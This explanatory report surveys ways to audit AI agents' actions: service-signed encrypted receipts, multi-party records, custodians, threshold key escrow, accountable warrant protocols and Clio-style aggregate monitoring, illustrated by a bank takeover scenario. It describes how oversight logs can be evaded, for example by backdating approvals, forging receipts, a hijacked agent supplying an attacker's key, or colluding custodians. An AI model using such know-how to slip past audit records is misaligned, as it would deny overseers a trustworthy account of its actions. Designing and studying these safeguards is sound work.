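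Because the service signs the encrypted record, anyone can check who issued a receipt without being able to read it. Even the owner learns fairly little from a single receipt. A compliance officer at the bank would see that a call to the data service succeeded at 09:14, but would see only a hash of the request. Guessing was a weakness when plain hashes were kept in a readable log, but it can help the auditor here, because the officer can write out a request for Birch's prices, hash it and compare the result with the hash in the receipt.

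Creating and verifying receipts takes little computing time. In Figuera's tests, each receipt was 467 bytes, whatever the size of the action. On a laptop with an Apple M2 chip, the median time was about 0.45 milliseconds to create a receipt and 0.28 milliseconds to verify one. He estimates that an owner could check 100,000 receipts in about 32 seconds of processor time. The tests used a mock log running inside the same program, so the times exclude network delay. He suggests that a service answer the agent first and submit the receipt in the background. The agent would then not have to wait for the log, but the receipt might be lost if the service crashed before submitting it.

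### The owner's key inside the token

The data service has to encrypt the receipt for an owner it has probably never dealt with, and no directory lists which agent belongs to whom. If the service accepted a key from the agent, a hijacked agent could supply an attacker's key, and only the attacker could then open the receipts on the log.

Sello puts the owner's 32-byte public key into the token, which is a JSON Web Signature, a standard format for signed data. The token's issuer signs the key together with the token's other contents, and the service verifies that signature before using the key. An agent that substitutes another key invalidates the signature, and a thief who reuses a captured token cannot redirect the receipts. Figuera searched the related standards and found no earlier way of binding an encryption key to a token. The closest, DPoP, binds a signing key. Sello relies on the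 issuer, who could put any key into the token.

### What can go wrong with a receipt

Everyone can read the header, which could be a serious leak for the bank. A trader watching the public log would see the data service and the law firm's mail server issue receipts for the same token, 77 minutes apart. If the trader knew that the firm acts for Alder, he could guess that somebody was preparing a deal. Anyone who obtained the token itself could hash it and find every receipt the agent had left.

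A data service that colluded with the bank could also sign a receipt for a call that never took place, or sign nothing. Figuera relies on many services being involved, because a real action that used several of them should have left a receipt from each. That gives little protection for the price download, which involved only one service, and an action that calls no service leaves no receipt.

Someone who steals a service's signing key can forge receipts and date them before the theft. Sello therefore relies on the time the log received each receipt, which the thief cannot backdate. Once the service revokes the key, owners reject any receipts the log receives from then on. They still accept those it received earlier, including forgeries that reached the log between the theft and the revocation.

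The first version of Sello has no means of recovery, so an owner who loses the private key can never read past receipts again.

### When the owner is under examination

The bank deploys the agent in the takeover, so it is the owner and gets the receipts. This works well if the bank wants to check on its agent, or on a company that hosts it. It could also work for a client like Alder. If Alder held the owner's key, the bank could neither read nor forge the receipts for work done on Alder's behalf. But if the bank holds the key, a regulator investigating the bank would find receipts on the log that only the bank could open.

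The regulator needs its own key to audit the owner. Figuera sketches, but has not built, an extension in which the service encrypts each receipt to two public keys, the owner's and one that a regulator publishes in an official registry. The regulator could then decrypt receipts without the owner's cooperation.

A second key would not be enough if the bank issued its own tokens, because the bank could leave the regulator's key out. Services would have to reject tokens without that key or add it themselves. The regulator would also have trouble finding the receipts, because an owner finds them by hashing the token, and a bank that wants to hide the download will not hand over the token. The regulator could try its key on every receipt in the log, which is slow but requires nothing from the bank.

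Several other products also issue "receipts" for agent actions. Figuera compared Sello with seven of them and found that the signing key is usually on the operator's side. In Agent Receipts, the agent platform signs. In AgentROA, a gateway in the operator's network signs, and Pipelock's independent signer is only planned. An auditor should treat receipts signed this way as entries in an operator-held log. By Figuera's scoring, only Sello combines signing by the called service, encryption to the owner, a public log and lookup by the owner. He chose those criteria himself, and one score looks too harsh, because he gives Signet no credit for signing by the called service even though he reports that it lets the called server sign its responses with its own key.

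### Records from several sides

A receipt shows that a service received a call, but not why the agent made it or who had approved it. *An Architecture for Auditing AI Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kuehlewind and Birkholz, 2026), a draft submitted to the IETF, proposes that every participant record its own part. The user's side records instructions and approvals, the agent records its actions and delegations, and each service records the requests it receives. Participants pass a shared identifier along with the work, so an auditor can join the records afterwards.

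For the takeover, this would produce a record of the handover to the sub-agent at 10:10, including what the sub-agent was allowed to do and until when. Another record would show that the agent's permission to send the draft began with the lead banker's approval at 10:25. The law firm's mail service would record the e-mail at 10:31 under the same identifier. An auditor could use these records from different systems to trace the e-mail back to the approval, and would easily notice any inconsistency between them.

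But several records of the same action may not be independent of each other. The lead banker and the agent both belong to the bank, and no outsider saw the approval. Kuehlewind and Birkholz want the auditing service that collects and signs the records to be separate from the parties it records, with a public log as a further safeguard. They acknowledge that the architecture cannot deal with a service that refuses to record what happened, or with an operator that colludes across all the roles. Their record formats are only illustrative so far.

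The shared identifier also weakens confidentiality, because the information sent with it can reveal to the law firm or the data service how large the bank's project is and who took part in it earlier. Kuehlewind and Birkholz suggest replacing that history with a meaningless identifier when a request leaves the organisation, and keeping the key to it only in the originating side's audit store. The bank would almost have to do this. The regulator would then need the bank's store to connect the outside records to the inside ones, so the outside records would lose some of the independence they were supposed to provide.

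*Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (Nguyen and Husain, 2026) has the receiving organisation keep a log as part of protecting its own data. Suppose the data service runs an agent that answers requests from other companies' agents, such as the bank's. A checkpoint in front of the data service's agent verifies the caller's identity and certificate, confirms that the data service's agent is running its approved model, tools and instructions, and applies rules to every database read or write. The checkpoint adds each action it allows to a signed hash chain, recording the caller's identity, the model that acted, the time, the tool and a hash of the arguments. The bank cannot edit this chain, so an auditor could compare it with the bank's own log.

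In a simulation with 14 kinds of attack, the checks together raised the share of attacks stopped from 43% to 84%. The log did not contribute to that increase, because it records actions and does not block them. Nguyen and Husain acknowledge that the log has the usual weaknesses of a hash chain without a witness. Those weaknesses matter less when the data service keeps the log and the bank is under examination, since the data service has less reason to rewrite it. The simulation did not test the most relevant question, whether separately kept logs would agree or expose a cheat, because all eight simulated organisations ran in one process and wrote to a shared log.

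### Why a service would take part

Sello is of no use to the bank unless the data service and the law firm adopt it, and neither gains much by doing so because most of the benefit would go to the agent's owner. A service would have to maintain a signing key and submit every receipt, and it might worry that a signed receipt could be used as evidence against it in a dispute. Figuera acknowledges that no service has adopted Sello as of 2026.

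Figuera suggests that regulation could change this. The EU's AI Act will require high-risk AI systems to log events automatically, and the organisations that deploy them to keep the logs for six months. If the European Commission specified a receipt format for these logs, services would have to adopt it. I expect this to be harder than it sounds, because the logging duties concern the AI system and the organisation that deploys it. Lawmakers would have to extend them to services that merely answer an agent's requests, such as a company that sells share prices.

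He also suggests tying receipts to payment, so that a service gets paid for an agent's call only if it issues a receipt. This seems the most promising of his ideas because it gives the service its own reason to sign, but it depends on the payment companies and would not help with free services. Finally, he suggests that trustworthy services could charge more, which requires customers who value receipts enough to pay for them.

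Under Nguyen and Husain's approach, a company that lets outside agents into its database can keep a log without waiting for anyone else to join, and it already has a reason to, because it wants to know what the agents did there. But the auditor has to ask each company for its records and may have no right to them. With Sello, the receipts would already be on a public log.

### A custodian for the operator's own record

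An operator can hire a custodian without persuading all the services it deals with to change their software. *AI Agent Execution Profile of SCITT* (Emirdag, 2026), another IETF draft, sets out rules for such custody. SCITT (Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust) is an IETF framework for registering signed statements in append-only logs. Under the draft, the operator writes and signs a record of each "material action", and an independent evidence custodian stores it. Material actions include payments, contracts, access to regulated data, and hard-to-reverse changes to outside systems. The e-mail to the law firm would qualify, but the bank might argue that the valuation and the refusal to the trader do not.

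Before accepting a record, the custodian checks the bank's signature, the link to the previous record's hash and the sequence number. It also checks that the bank's software captured the action no more than 300 seconds before submitting the record. It then returns a signed confirmation with the record's number, the record's hash and the time of admission. Emirdag calls this confirmation an evidence receipt, but the custodian has observed only that a record arrived.

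The confirmation still exposes backdating, much as a witness's fingerprint does. The rules limit the delay between capture and submission but not between action and capture, so the bank could invent the lead banker's approval at 14:00 and date it 10:25. But the approval would have a later sequence number than the e-mail, and the custodian's confirmation would show that it arrived in the afternoon. If the bank had submitted the false approval at 10:26, the deception would have worked. Gaps in the sequence numbers reveal missing records, but not actions that were never numbered.

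Each record contains hashes of the agent's input and output, with optional summaries, so the custodian does not need to see everything. The operator can also remove sensitive values before signing, leaving a plain SHA-256 hash of each, but these hashes are as open to guessing as those in Sharif's format. Emirdag warns that the timing and number of records can reveal what an agent is doing, and asks custodians to protect this information as strictly as the contents.

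### The designated third party

American securities firms offer a working precedent for relying on an outside party. Rule 17a-4 of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal markets regulator, sets record-keeping requirements for broker-dealers, the firms that trade securities for customers or themselves. The SEC's *Electronic Recordkeeping Requirements for Broker-Dealers* (2022) describes the old requirement and why the agency changed it.

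A broker-dealer that kept required records only in electronic form had to have a third party that could access its storage and download from it. The third party filed a written undertaking with the body that examined the firm, for most firms the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). In the undertaking, the third party promised to give regulators, on reasonable request, the information they needed to download the records. It also promised to take reasonable steps to provide access, and to download the records itself if the firm failed to do so after reasonable notice.

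This outsider's role was to give regulators another way to get the records if the firm was unwilling or too disorganised to produce them. It did not write the records and did not have to store them, so the arrangement helps auditors obtain records but does very little to ensure that they are true. A separate part of the rule covers outsiders who prepare or maintain a firm's records. They must acknowledge that the records belong to the firm, let the regulator examine them, and supply copies promptly.

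In 2021, the SEC proposed to replace the third party with a senior officer of the firm. Critics had called the third-party requirement outdated and said that giving an outsider access to systems and client information "needlessly exposes firms to data leakage and cybersecurity threats". NCC Group defended the requirement, arguing that firms have a clear incentive to cooperate when regulators can obtain the records without them. This argument is sound, because a firm gains little by stalling if someone else can hand over the records. 17a-4, LLC, a company named after the rule, also defended the requirement and wrote that its regular meetings with clients brought their compliance and technology staff together, but it had an obvious interest in keeping the requirement.

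The final rule lets a firm keep using a third party or designate an executive officer who has access to the records and the ability to provide them, according to FINRA's *Exchange Act Rule 17a-4 Amendments* (2022). The officer may appoint up to two other officers and three specialists to help, but remains responsible. Firms had to comply by 3 May 2023. The amendment also relaxed the requirement to use storage that nobody can overwrite or erase, so a firm may now instead use a system that keeps a time-stamped trail of every change and can recreate the original record.

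The executive officer is probably an adequate substitute when a firm is well-meaning but badly organised, because the regulator knows whom to hold responsible. The safeguard is much weaker if the firm is dishonest. If the bank's leadership wanted to hide the price download, the regulator would have to request the file from someone who might be involved in hiding it. The SEC accepted this risk so that fewer outsiders would have access to sensitive systems, and a bank planning a confidential takeover would face the same choice.

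### When the custodian fails or takes sides

A custodian may lose its data, go out of business or suffer a break-in. The SEC's rule addresses loss by keeping the firm responsible for its records even when it hires someone else to maintain them, and by requiring a backup system or equivalent redundancy. The same approach would suit agent logs, with the bank keeping the full log and the custodian a copy. A break-in is harder to repair, because a custodian that serves many banks holds secrets from all of them. The intruder could not forge the banks' signatures, and anyone who had kept an earlier confirmation could detect rewritten hashes, but neither safeguard could undo the disclosure of the banks' information.

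Emirdag requires a custodian with no financial or operational interest in the agent's behaviour. That rules out the bank's own subsidiary, but a custodian that depends on the bank's fees still has a conflict of interest. The SEC's definition of a designated third party has a similar gap, since it requires only that the third party not be affiliated with the firm. The undertaking partly makes up for this, because the third party makes its promise to the regulators as well as to its client. Emirdag concedes that a custodian colluding with the bank could fabricate, suppress or change records without detection by anyone who relies only on that custodian. Kuehlewind and Birkholz recommend registering important records with several logs and checking that the logs agree, so that the bank would have to corrupt all of them.

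Several custodians cost more than one, and even one can slow an agent down. Emirdag's hash chain requires each agent's records to enter in a single sequence. If the custodian assigns the sequence numbers, the bank's recorder must wait for a reply before it can finish the next record. The delay would hardly matter for an agent that takes eight actions in a morning, but it might for one that makes thousands of small payments. The bank can avoid the delay by numbering the records itself.

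Liability can be a greater obstacle to outside record-keeping than computing. Broker-dealers told the SEC that many cloud companies could not give the traditional undertaking for outside record-keepers, because the files were encrypted and only the broker-dealer could open them. Some cloud companies refused because they did not want the liability. The SEC pointed out that a cloud company can still block access to the files, and it wrote a narrower undertaking. In it, the company promises to help the regulator as far as it can and not to obstruct an examination, provided the broker-dealer can reach its records without the company's help.

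A cloud company that keeps this promise can give the regulator a complete set of encrypted files that the regulator cannot read. A custodian of agent logs would be in the same position if the bank encrypted the entries and kept the only key. The custodian would protect the log from deletion and learn almost nothing about Birch, but the auditors would need the bank's permission to find out what the agent had done.

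## Encrypted logs whose keys are held in escrow

If the bank had deposited the key with an outsider beforehand, a regulator who has only the encrypted files could get the key from that outsider. But the outsider could then read about Alder's offer at any time. Supporters of key escrow would therefore divide the key among several holders, so that a set number of them must cooperate before anyone can read an entry. They think the bank can then safely keep a full record of what its agent does, because no single party can open it.

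Encryption matters most when nobody can edit the log. *Separating Disclosure from Authorization* (2026), which describes a system for governing companies' agents, points out that a tamper-evident log puts a company's most heavily regulated data in the component that is hardest to change. If an agent sends an e-mail for a customer, its address, subject line and text may stay in the log for years. If the company removes these details before logging, an auditor can't tell what is missing. With encryption, the company can keep the whole entry and decide later who may read it.

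No company appears to have deployed key escrow for an AI agent's action log. Cryptographers devised the methods for database logs and court warrants, and using them for agents is still a proposal. The closest work is *TRUST* (2026), a framework in which many outsiders check an AI system's reasoning, though it doesn't cover actions. It encrypts each step with its own key, and a set number of parties must cooperate to release the keys. An auditor receives the keys to one step and the steps that lead directly into it, so no auditor can reconstruct the whole. Figuera leaves key escrow out of the first version of Sello, and *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (2026) applies the idea of divided knowledge to agents' identities, not their logs.

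Storing the log with a custodian stops the bank from destroying it, but the bank could still refuse to open it unless outsiders hold the keys. The bank should give the log and the keys to different parties, because a custodian with enough keys could read the whole log. Escrow protects only the log and does not hide the deal from the bankers or the provider.

### A key for every entry

If one key opened the whole log, an auditor investigating the 10:31 e-mail could also read the valuation. To avoid this, the recorder can generate a new random key for each entry, encrypt the entry with it, and encrypt that key with the holders' public key. To open the e-mail's entry, the holders decrypt only its key, and the other seven entries stay closed. The bank could instead use one key for each client matter. That is easier to manage and suits an investigator who needs every entry on a matter, but an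 auditor with a question about one e-mail would then see the entire Alder file.

The Agent Flight Recorder, by Bindschaedler and colleagues, also has a key for each entry, but the operator keeps the master secret used to derive those keys, so it is not an escrow scheme. The bank could not easily turn it into one by dividing the master secret among outsiders, because they would normally have to reassemble the secret to open even one entry, and anyone who saw it could then derive the key to every other entry.

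Deletion also becomes easier. *aiAuthZ* (2026), a system that checks agents' permissions on a separate machine, erases the encrypted contents of old entries. Its hash chain still verifies afterwards because it covers a digest of each entry's content, not the encrypted text. In an escrowed log with a new public key every month, the holders could erase their shares of an old month's key, which would also make any forgotten copies of that month's entries unreadable. If any two of three holders can open the log, at least two must erase their shares for this to work.

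### Dividing a secret among three holders

In 1979, Adi Shamir published the standard method of dividing a secret. A dealer hides the secret in a random curve and gives each holder one point on the curve. As *Secret Sharing in 5G-MEC* (2025) defines the scheme, the dealer picks a random polynomial f of degree k − 1, where k is the number of holders needed to recover the secret and f(0) is the secret. When two holders are enough, the polynomial is a straight line.

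Suppose the secret is 7, and all arithmetic uses remainders after division by 11, so that 13 counts as 2. The dealer happens to draw a slope of 3:

f(x) = 7 + 3x mod 11

The three holders receive f(1) = 10, f(2) = 2 and f(3) = 5. Any two of them can work out the line and its value at x = 0.

- Holders 1 and 2 see the line go from 10 to 2 in one step. A fall of 8 counts as a rise of 3, so one step earlier the line stood at 10 − 3 = 7.
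- Holders 2 and 3 see it rise from 2 to 5, which is also 3. Two steps before x = 2 it stood at 2 − 6 = −4, which counts as 7.
- Holders 1 and 3 see it go from 10 to 5 in two steps. A fall of 5 counts as a rise of 6, or 3 a step, and they too arrive at 7.

One holder alone learns nothing about the secret. Holder 1 knows that the line passes through 10 at x = 1. If the secret were 0, the slope would have to be 10; if it were 1, the slope would be 9, and so on. Each of the eleven possible secrets fits exactly one slope, and the dealer drew the slope at random, so all eleven remain equally likely. More computing power would not help, because the share doesn't contain the information. The same reasoning applies to a real key, which has far more than eleven possible values.

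The dealer can give some holders more say than others. *Information-Theoretic Threshold Designated-Verifier Digital Signatures for Resource-Constrained Devices* (2026) notes that more important participants can receive more shares. For example, with five shares and a threshold of three, a regulator's representative might hold two shares and three other parties one each. The representative could then open the log with any one of the other parties, but opening it without the representative would require all three of them.

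The dealer is the weak point because it knows the whole key at the start. If the bank is the dealer, it can keep a copy and read the log whenever it likes. The holders can avoid this by generating the key jointly, so that each gets a share and nobody sees the whole key.

### Theft and loss

The holders must protect the key from thieves without losing it themselves. Suppose each of three holders has a 5% chance of letting a thief copy its share, independently of the others, and any two shares open the log. The chance that the thief gets at least two shares is

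3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³ ≈ 0.7%

The thief could rob any of three pairs of holders while the remaining one stays safe, and the chance that he robs all three holders is 0.05³. Now suppose each holder also has a 5% chance of being unable to help when an auditor asks, perhaps because it has lost its share or closed down. If two or more holders can't help, nobody can open the log, and the same calculation puts the chance of that at 0.7% too.

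| Arrangement | Chance that a thief can read the log | Chance that nobody can open it |
|---|---|---|
| One holder | 5% | 5% |
| Two holders, both needed | 0.25% | 9.75% |
| Three holders, any two needed | 0.7% | 0.7% |
| Three holders, all needed | 0.01% | 14.3% |
| Five holders, any three needed | 0.1% | 0.1% |

Requiring every holder to cooperate makes theft very unlikely, but about one log in seven would be unreadable when somebody needed it. Requiring only a majority of three or five holders seems much better for an audit log, which is useless if nobody can open it.

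But all these figures are too optimistic, because real holders tend to fail together. Three holders may run the same software, so one flaw exposes them all, or store their shares with the same cloud company. One court may have power over all three. They may also depend on the bank for their fees, which makes collusion easier. If there is a 1% chance that a single flaw exposes every share, the chance of theft in the two-of-three arrangement rises from 0.7% to about 1.7%, and adding holders with the same flaw can't bring it below 1%. A bank should therefore choose holders that differ in software, country and who pays them before adding more.

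The holders must also behave properly for as long as their shares exist. *Conditional Disclosure as a Coordination Device* (2026) describes what this requires of trustees who publish a list of signatories only if enough people sign. Enough trustees must remain available to open the list, any group that colludes must be too small to open it, and the trustees must erase their shares if the campaign fails. The holders of a log's key would have to meet similar conditions for years, since former holders who kept their old shares could still combine them.

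### Decrypting without assembling the key

If two holders recover the secret as in the example, the whole key ends up on one machine, and anyone with access to that machine can copy it. Threshold decryption avoids this by having each holder apply its share to the encrypted key of one entry and give the auditor only the result. The auditor combines the results and can read only that entry.

The shares 10 and 2 illustrate this. The arithmetic now uses remainders after division by 23, because the powers of 2 then repeat every eleven steps, so the exponents follow the same rules as the shares.

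1. The public key is 2⁷ = 128, which counts as 13.
2. To encrypt an entry's key, the recorder draws a random number, say 5. It stores 2⁵, which counts as 9, and multiplies the entry's key by a mask, 13⁵, which counts as 4.
3. Holder 1 raises the stored 9 to the power of its share, 10, and returns 18. Holder 2 raises it to the power of 2 and returns 12.
4. The auditor needs the result that the full secret would have given. Since 2 × 10 − 2 = 18, which counts as 7 in the arithmetic of the shares, the auditor squares holder 1's result and divides it by holder 2's.
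5. The square of 18 is 324, which counts as 2. Dividing by 12 gives 4, because 4 × 12 = 48 also counts as 2. The auditor has the mask and can remove it from the entry's key.

Nobody ever computed the 7, and neither holder revealed its share. With numbers this small, anyone could work backwards from the results to the shares, so real systems use numbers far too large for that.

Each holder can also keep a record of when it used its share. *Lockbox* (2026), a design for processing sensitive documents in the cloud, keeps its keys in a vault that does not release them. The vault logs the time of each use and the requester's identity, so a reviewer can spot unexpected uses. The bank's key holders could store their shares this way, but they would then rely on the cloud company's log, and they would be less independent of each other if they all chose the same company.

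### Searching a log that nobody can read

An investigator who wants every entry about Birch can't tell which encrypted entries to ask for. If the key holders decrypted the whole log so that she could search it, she would also see all the unrelated entries. *Building an Encrypted and Searchable Audit Log* (Waters, Balfanz and colleagues, 2004) describes a scheme that lets her search for one approved keyword and decrypt only the matching entries.

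Their method relies on identity-based encryption, in which any piece of text can serve as a public key. Whoever holds a master secret can compute the matching private key. In their design, that is one trusted party, the "audit escrow agent". The recorder picks keywords from each entry and labels them, so that a search for a user's name doesn't return queries that merely mention it. The bank's recorder might choose "company: Birch" and "tool: e-mail". For each keyword, the recorder encrypts a fixed marker followed by the entry's own key, using the keyword as the public key, and attaches the result to the entry as a tag.

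To find the entries about Birch, the investigator takes four steps.

1. She asks the trusted party for permission to search for "company: Birch".
2. If the trusted party agrees, it computes the private key for that phrase and gives it to her.
3. She tries this key on every tag in the log. If the result begins with the marker, the entry matches, and the rest of the result is the entry's key.
4. She uses that key to decrypt the entry.

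If the underlying encryption is sound, she can't use her permission for one keyword to create permission for another, however many permissions she collects. Nobody can tell from the tags which keywords an entry has, or whether two entries share one. Waters and colleagues also considered a faster version, in which each recorder shares a secret with the trusted party. They rejected it because anyone who broke into a recorder could use that secret to search and decrypt its log.

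Waters and colleagues built a prototype that logged database queries. On a computer of the time, the prototype took 180 milliseconds to add a tag for a new keyword and 5 milliseconds for one it had used before. Searching took 81 milliseconds per entry, so searching a million entries would have taken about 22 hours. A shared index for each block of entries would make searches faster, but someone could get an idea of how common a keyword is from the length of its item in the index.

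The design has two weaknesses for a bank that trusts nobody completely. The trusted party can search for anything it likes, and Waters and colleagues assume that no one compromises it. The bank could probably divide the master secret among its key holders, because computing a private key only requires multiplying a number derived from the keyword by the master secret. Each holder could multiply that number by its share, and the investigator could combine the results.

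The other weakness is that permission to search for a keyword never expires. An investigator given permission to search one morning's entries for "company: Birch" could also search last year's entries and next year's. *Time-Scoped Searching of Encrypted Audit Logs* (Davis, Monrose and Reiter, 2004) limits each search to approved keywords in approved periods and guarantees that the investigator receives every match. The log's owner does not trust the investigator and does not fully trust the server, which an intruder may take over at any time. But the guarantee depends on the server logging honestly until it is taken over, so it does not cover an action that a dishonest bank never logged.

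For extra caution, Waters and colleagues suggest leaving the entry's key out of the tags. The investigator could then find the matching entries but would have to go back to the trusted party to read them. This suits threshold escrow, because the holders would see how many entries a search matched before deciding whether to open any.

### Leaving a trace of every opening

Decrypting a log entry leaves no trace in it. *Abuse Resistant Law Enforcement Access Systems* (Green, Kaptchuk and Van Laer, 2021) contrasts this with the theft of a signing key, which may come to light when somebody finds a forged certificate. A thief with a decryption key can read entries for years without being detected. Rules about when key holders may open a log are therefore of little use unless outsiders can check that the holders followed them. Much of the research on such checks concerns police access to private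 data.

Kroll, Felten and Boneh devised a protocol for an investigator, a court and a company that holds records. According to their summary, Princeton CITP's *Secure protocols for accountable warrant execution*, the court publishes a sealed version of each order, in effect a commitment to it. The investigator can read a record only with a valid order and its published sealed version, and the court can unseal the order if somebody challenges it later. The company doesn't necessarily learn which record the investigator opened. This is useful for an escrowed log because a custodian that knew could warn the bank.

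Under this protocol, a court can still approve a bad request, but it cannot later deny having done so. The researchers reported that one of their more advanced versions was reasonably fast on national-scale data sets.

*Practical Accountability of Secret Processes* (Frankle, Park and colleagues, 2018) focuses on what the public can check. In 2016, Google received 27,850 requests from American law enforcement agencies, covering 57,392 accounts. Google published these figures voluntarily, and they were one of the few public signs of how common such requests were. Courts often sealed the orders behind the requests and then forgot to unseal them. Also in 2016, a Brooklyn prosecutor was arrested after forging judges' signatures for about a year to spy on a love interest.

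In their system, a judge who issues an order posts a commitment to it on a public ledger, with the date the seal expires. The agency posts a commitment to its request for data, and the company posts one to its reply. The agency and the company add a zero-knowledge argument, which lets readers check that a statement is true without learning anything else. It might show that the agency requested data from the same account that the judge approved, without revealing the account. The prosecutor could not have produced a valid argument, because no judge had posted an order that matched his request.

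The courts also publish totals without revealing any individual judge's figures. Each judge splits a figure, such as the number of orders issued against Google, into twelve shares and sends one to each of twelve appeal courts. The appeal courts' computers calculate the total together, and each judge's figure stays secret as long as at least one of those computers remains secure.

Frankle and colleagues assume that agencies and companies may cheat but that courts follow the protocol. They admit that an agency and a company acting together could post nothing, or post consistent lies, without anyone detecting it from the ledger. They would rely on the judge at a later trial to ask where the evidence came from. In the bank's case, a regulator and enough key holders could similarly agree to skip the paperwork. A trial judge could catch them if the regulator used the log entries in court, but not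 if somebody used the entries to buy Birch shares. In MIT CSAIL (2018), Stephen Smith, a federal magistrate judge whose writing had inspired the work, called the system a proof of concept and hoped that court administrators would adopt it.

The rules for opening a log may be secret too. If the regulator published exactly how large a share purchase must be to justify a request, traders would buy slightly less. Goldwasser and Park's *Public Accountability vs. Secret Laws* uses zero-knowledge arguments to show that secret records comply with secret rules, and the records can't be backdated. This would stop a regulator from inventing a rule after opening the log, though outsiders couldn't judge whether the rule was reasonable.

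### Making publication a condition

A better system would make it mathematically impossible, even for dishonest key holders, to open an entry before publishing the request. Green and colleagues examined whether this is possible for encrypted messages and found that it depends on whether the request comes before or after the message is encrypted.

Access limited by a warrant has been shown to be workable if the warrant comes before the message. Law enforcement publishes information about an approved warrant on a public ledger, along with an encrypted form of the warrant. The sender's software fetches the latest version and attaches a second encrypted copy of each message, which law enforcement can read only if the warrant covers that message. In the bank's case, the regulator could publish a request concerning the trader and then read any new log entry about him, but not the earlier entries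 from the morning of the takeover.

But auditors nearly always want to read entries from before anyone was suspicious. To allow this, Green and colleagues use witness encryption, which lets anyone decrypt a message with a proof of a chosen statement instead of a key (here, that a valid warrant is on the ledger). They prove that any system for reading past messages that meets their definition could be used to build a form of witness encryption for a statement closely tied to that system. Such encryption exists for a few special statements but is unlikely to exist for statements in general. They conclude that access to past messages may be inherently open to abuse. They don't propose deploying either system, and they don't address whether governments should have such access at all.

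This result matters a lot for agent logs because the bank has to encrypt each entry before anyone knows whether an auditor will need it. In practice, the holders of the key shares must enforce the rule by refusing to decrypt until the request is on the ledger. Green and colleagues criticise earlier systems in which investigators must go through an auditor to get a key, because the authorities may collude or somebody may steal the key unnoticed. The criticism applies to threshold escrow too, although a thief must steal shares from several holders, and a corrupt investigator must persuade several to collude.

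*Accountable Metadata-Hiding Escrow* offers a partial answer. It assumes that nobody can be trusted with a central decryption key, and argues that the certainty of detection will deter authorities from mass surveillance. The argument is convincing for an authority that would have to open thousands of logs, since each opening adds to the risk of detection. It is weaker for the takeover log, where one look at the offer price could be worth millions and the buyer might not care if somebody noticed six months later.

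Green and colleagues also require that the recipient can easily check whether the sender encrypted the message correctly. Without this check, the bank could fill an entry with encrypted nonsense, and the fingerprint and proofs would still be valid. The holders could instead open a random sample of entries from time to time. If 1% of the entries were nonsense, a sample of 100 would have about a 63% chance of including at least one. But opening a real entry reveals its contents to somebody, so the holders would do better to test old entries whose contents are no longer secret.

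### Opening the takeover log

Suppose the bank keeps the Alder log this way. An outside custodian stores the encrypted entries, and a witness holds a fingerprint of them. Any two of three parties can open an entry: the bank's compliance department, its outside audit firm and a notary appointed by the regulator. The compliance department can't read the log alone, but the audit firm and the notary can open it together without the bank's consent.

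The day after the agent's work, a newspaper reports the planned offer and Birch's share price jumps. The regulator notices that a trader at the bank had bought Birch shares the previous afternoon. It wants to know whether he learned of the deal from the agent, and whether the agent sent anything outside the bank.

1. The regulator writes a request that names the trader, describes his purchase and asks for two searches, "person:" followed by his name and "tool: e-mail". It limits both to the day of the purchase.
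2. A judge reads the request, approves it, and publishes a commitment to it on a public ledger, with a date six months away when the seal expires. The ledger shows that a request exists but not which bank or person it concerns.
3. The audit firm and the notary check that the commitment matches the request they received and that the judge signed it. They don't tell the compliance department, which might warn the trader.
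4. They jointly issue the keys for the two searches. The regulator runs the searches on the custodian's copy and finds two matches, entries 7 and 8.
5. Each holder applies its share to the encrypted keys of these two entries. The regulator combines the results, decrypts the entries and checks them against the witness's fingerprint.
6. After six months the judge unseals the request, and the bank and the trader learn of it. The regulator's annual report counts it among all the requests of the year, including those that judges refused.

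The rules should let the judge extend the seal if the investigation is still running, but only through a new public entry with a new date, so that the court can't forget the seal. The annual count should cover many banks, because a published count of one opening at one bank would warn the trader. Frankle and colleagues make a similar point about areas with little crime, where news that a judge has approved surveillance could warn the criminals.

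Entry 7 shows that the agent sent the draft only to Alder's law firm. Entry 8 shows that the trader asked the agent at 10:52 why it was looking at Birch, and that the agent declined to answer. So the agent didn't tell him about the deal, but several hours before he bought the shares, he already knew that it was looking at Birch. The valuation stays encrypted, so nobody at the regulator, the audit firm or the notary's office has learned the offer price from the log. To find out how the trader knew, the regulator will probably need the access records of the deal folder, which are in another system and not in escrow.

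## Monitoring that reveals totals or verdicts, not records

The regulator needed a judge, a public ledger and two key holders to open two entries of the Alder log. That effort is reasonable after a suspicious share purchase, but most oversight begins without a suspect. The bank's compliance department wants to know how often its agents e-mail documents to outsiders before anyone has approved them, and whether this is becoming more common. A few numbers would answer both questions. Aggregate monitoring shows reviewers patterns across many records but withholds the individual records. Its supporters conclude that most supervision doesn't require anyone to read Alder's letter of engagement.

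Some questions about a single action have a yes-or-no answer, such as whether the lead banker approved the draft before the agent sent it. Software could check this and give the auditor only the verdict. To produce either a total or a verdict, a program has to read the records or at least compute on them, so the auditor needs a reason to trust that program and whoever runs it.

### How Clio finds patterns

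The best-documented aggregate monitor for AI is Clio, which Anthropic built to learn what people use Claude for. Users send millions of messages a day, often about private matters, so human reviewers could not read them all and arguably should not (Tamkin, McCain et al., *Clio*, 2024). Claude models read the conversations instead, and the system works in five stages.

1. Facet extraction: a small model answers a set question about each conversation, such as what the user asked for, and leaves out anything private. Ordinary software counts simpler facets, such as the number of messages.
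2. Clustering: another model turns each answer into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that answers with similar meanings get similar numbers. A standard algorithm, k-means, then groups answers whose numbers are close together.
3. Removal of small clusters: Clio drops any group that has too few conversations or comes from too few accounts.
4. Summary: a larger model reads a sample of the answers in each group and writes a title and a description, again without private details.
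5. Privacy check: a model grades each description from 1, which could identify a person, to 5, which could identify nobody. Clio removes the descriptions that fail.

If Clio processed sessions from many banks' agents, an analyst might see a large cluster about valuing listed companies before a bid, which would include the Alder session. A group that contained only sessions about Birch would probably be too small to pass the third stage. If it did pass, the last two stages should keep Birch's name out of what the analyst sees, because Tamkin and colleagues treat as private any information that identifies a specific organisation.

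The 2024 tests, which used models that Anthropic has long since replaced, gave these results.

| What Tamkin and colleagues tested | Result |
|---|---|
| 200 summaries of conversations, checked by hand | 96% accurate |
| 5,904 assignments to clusters, checked by hand | On average, 3% of a cluster's conversations did not clearly belong |
| 19,476 invented conversations on known topics | 94% placed in the right broad category |
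| 19,488 invented conversations on harmful topics | 84% placed in the right broad category |
| Private information in a sample of 5,000 conversations | About 10% of the originals, 1.5% of the first summaries, none of the final descriptions |

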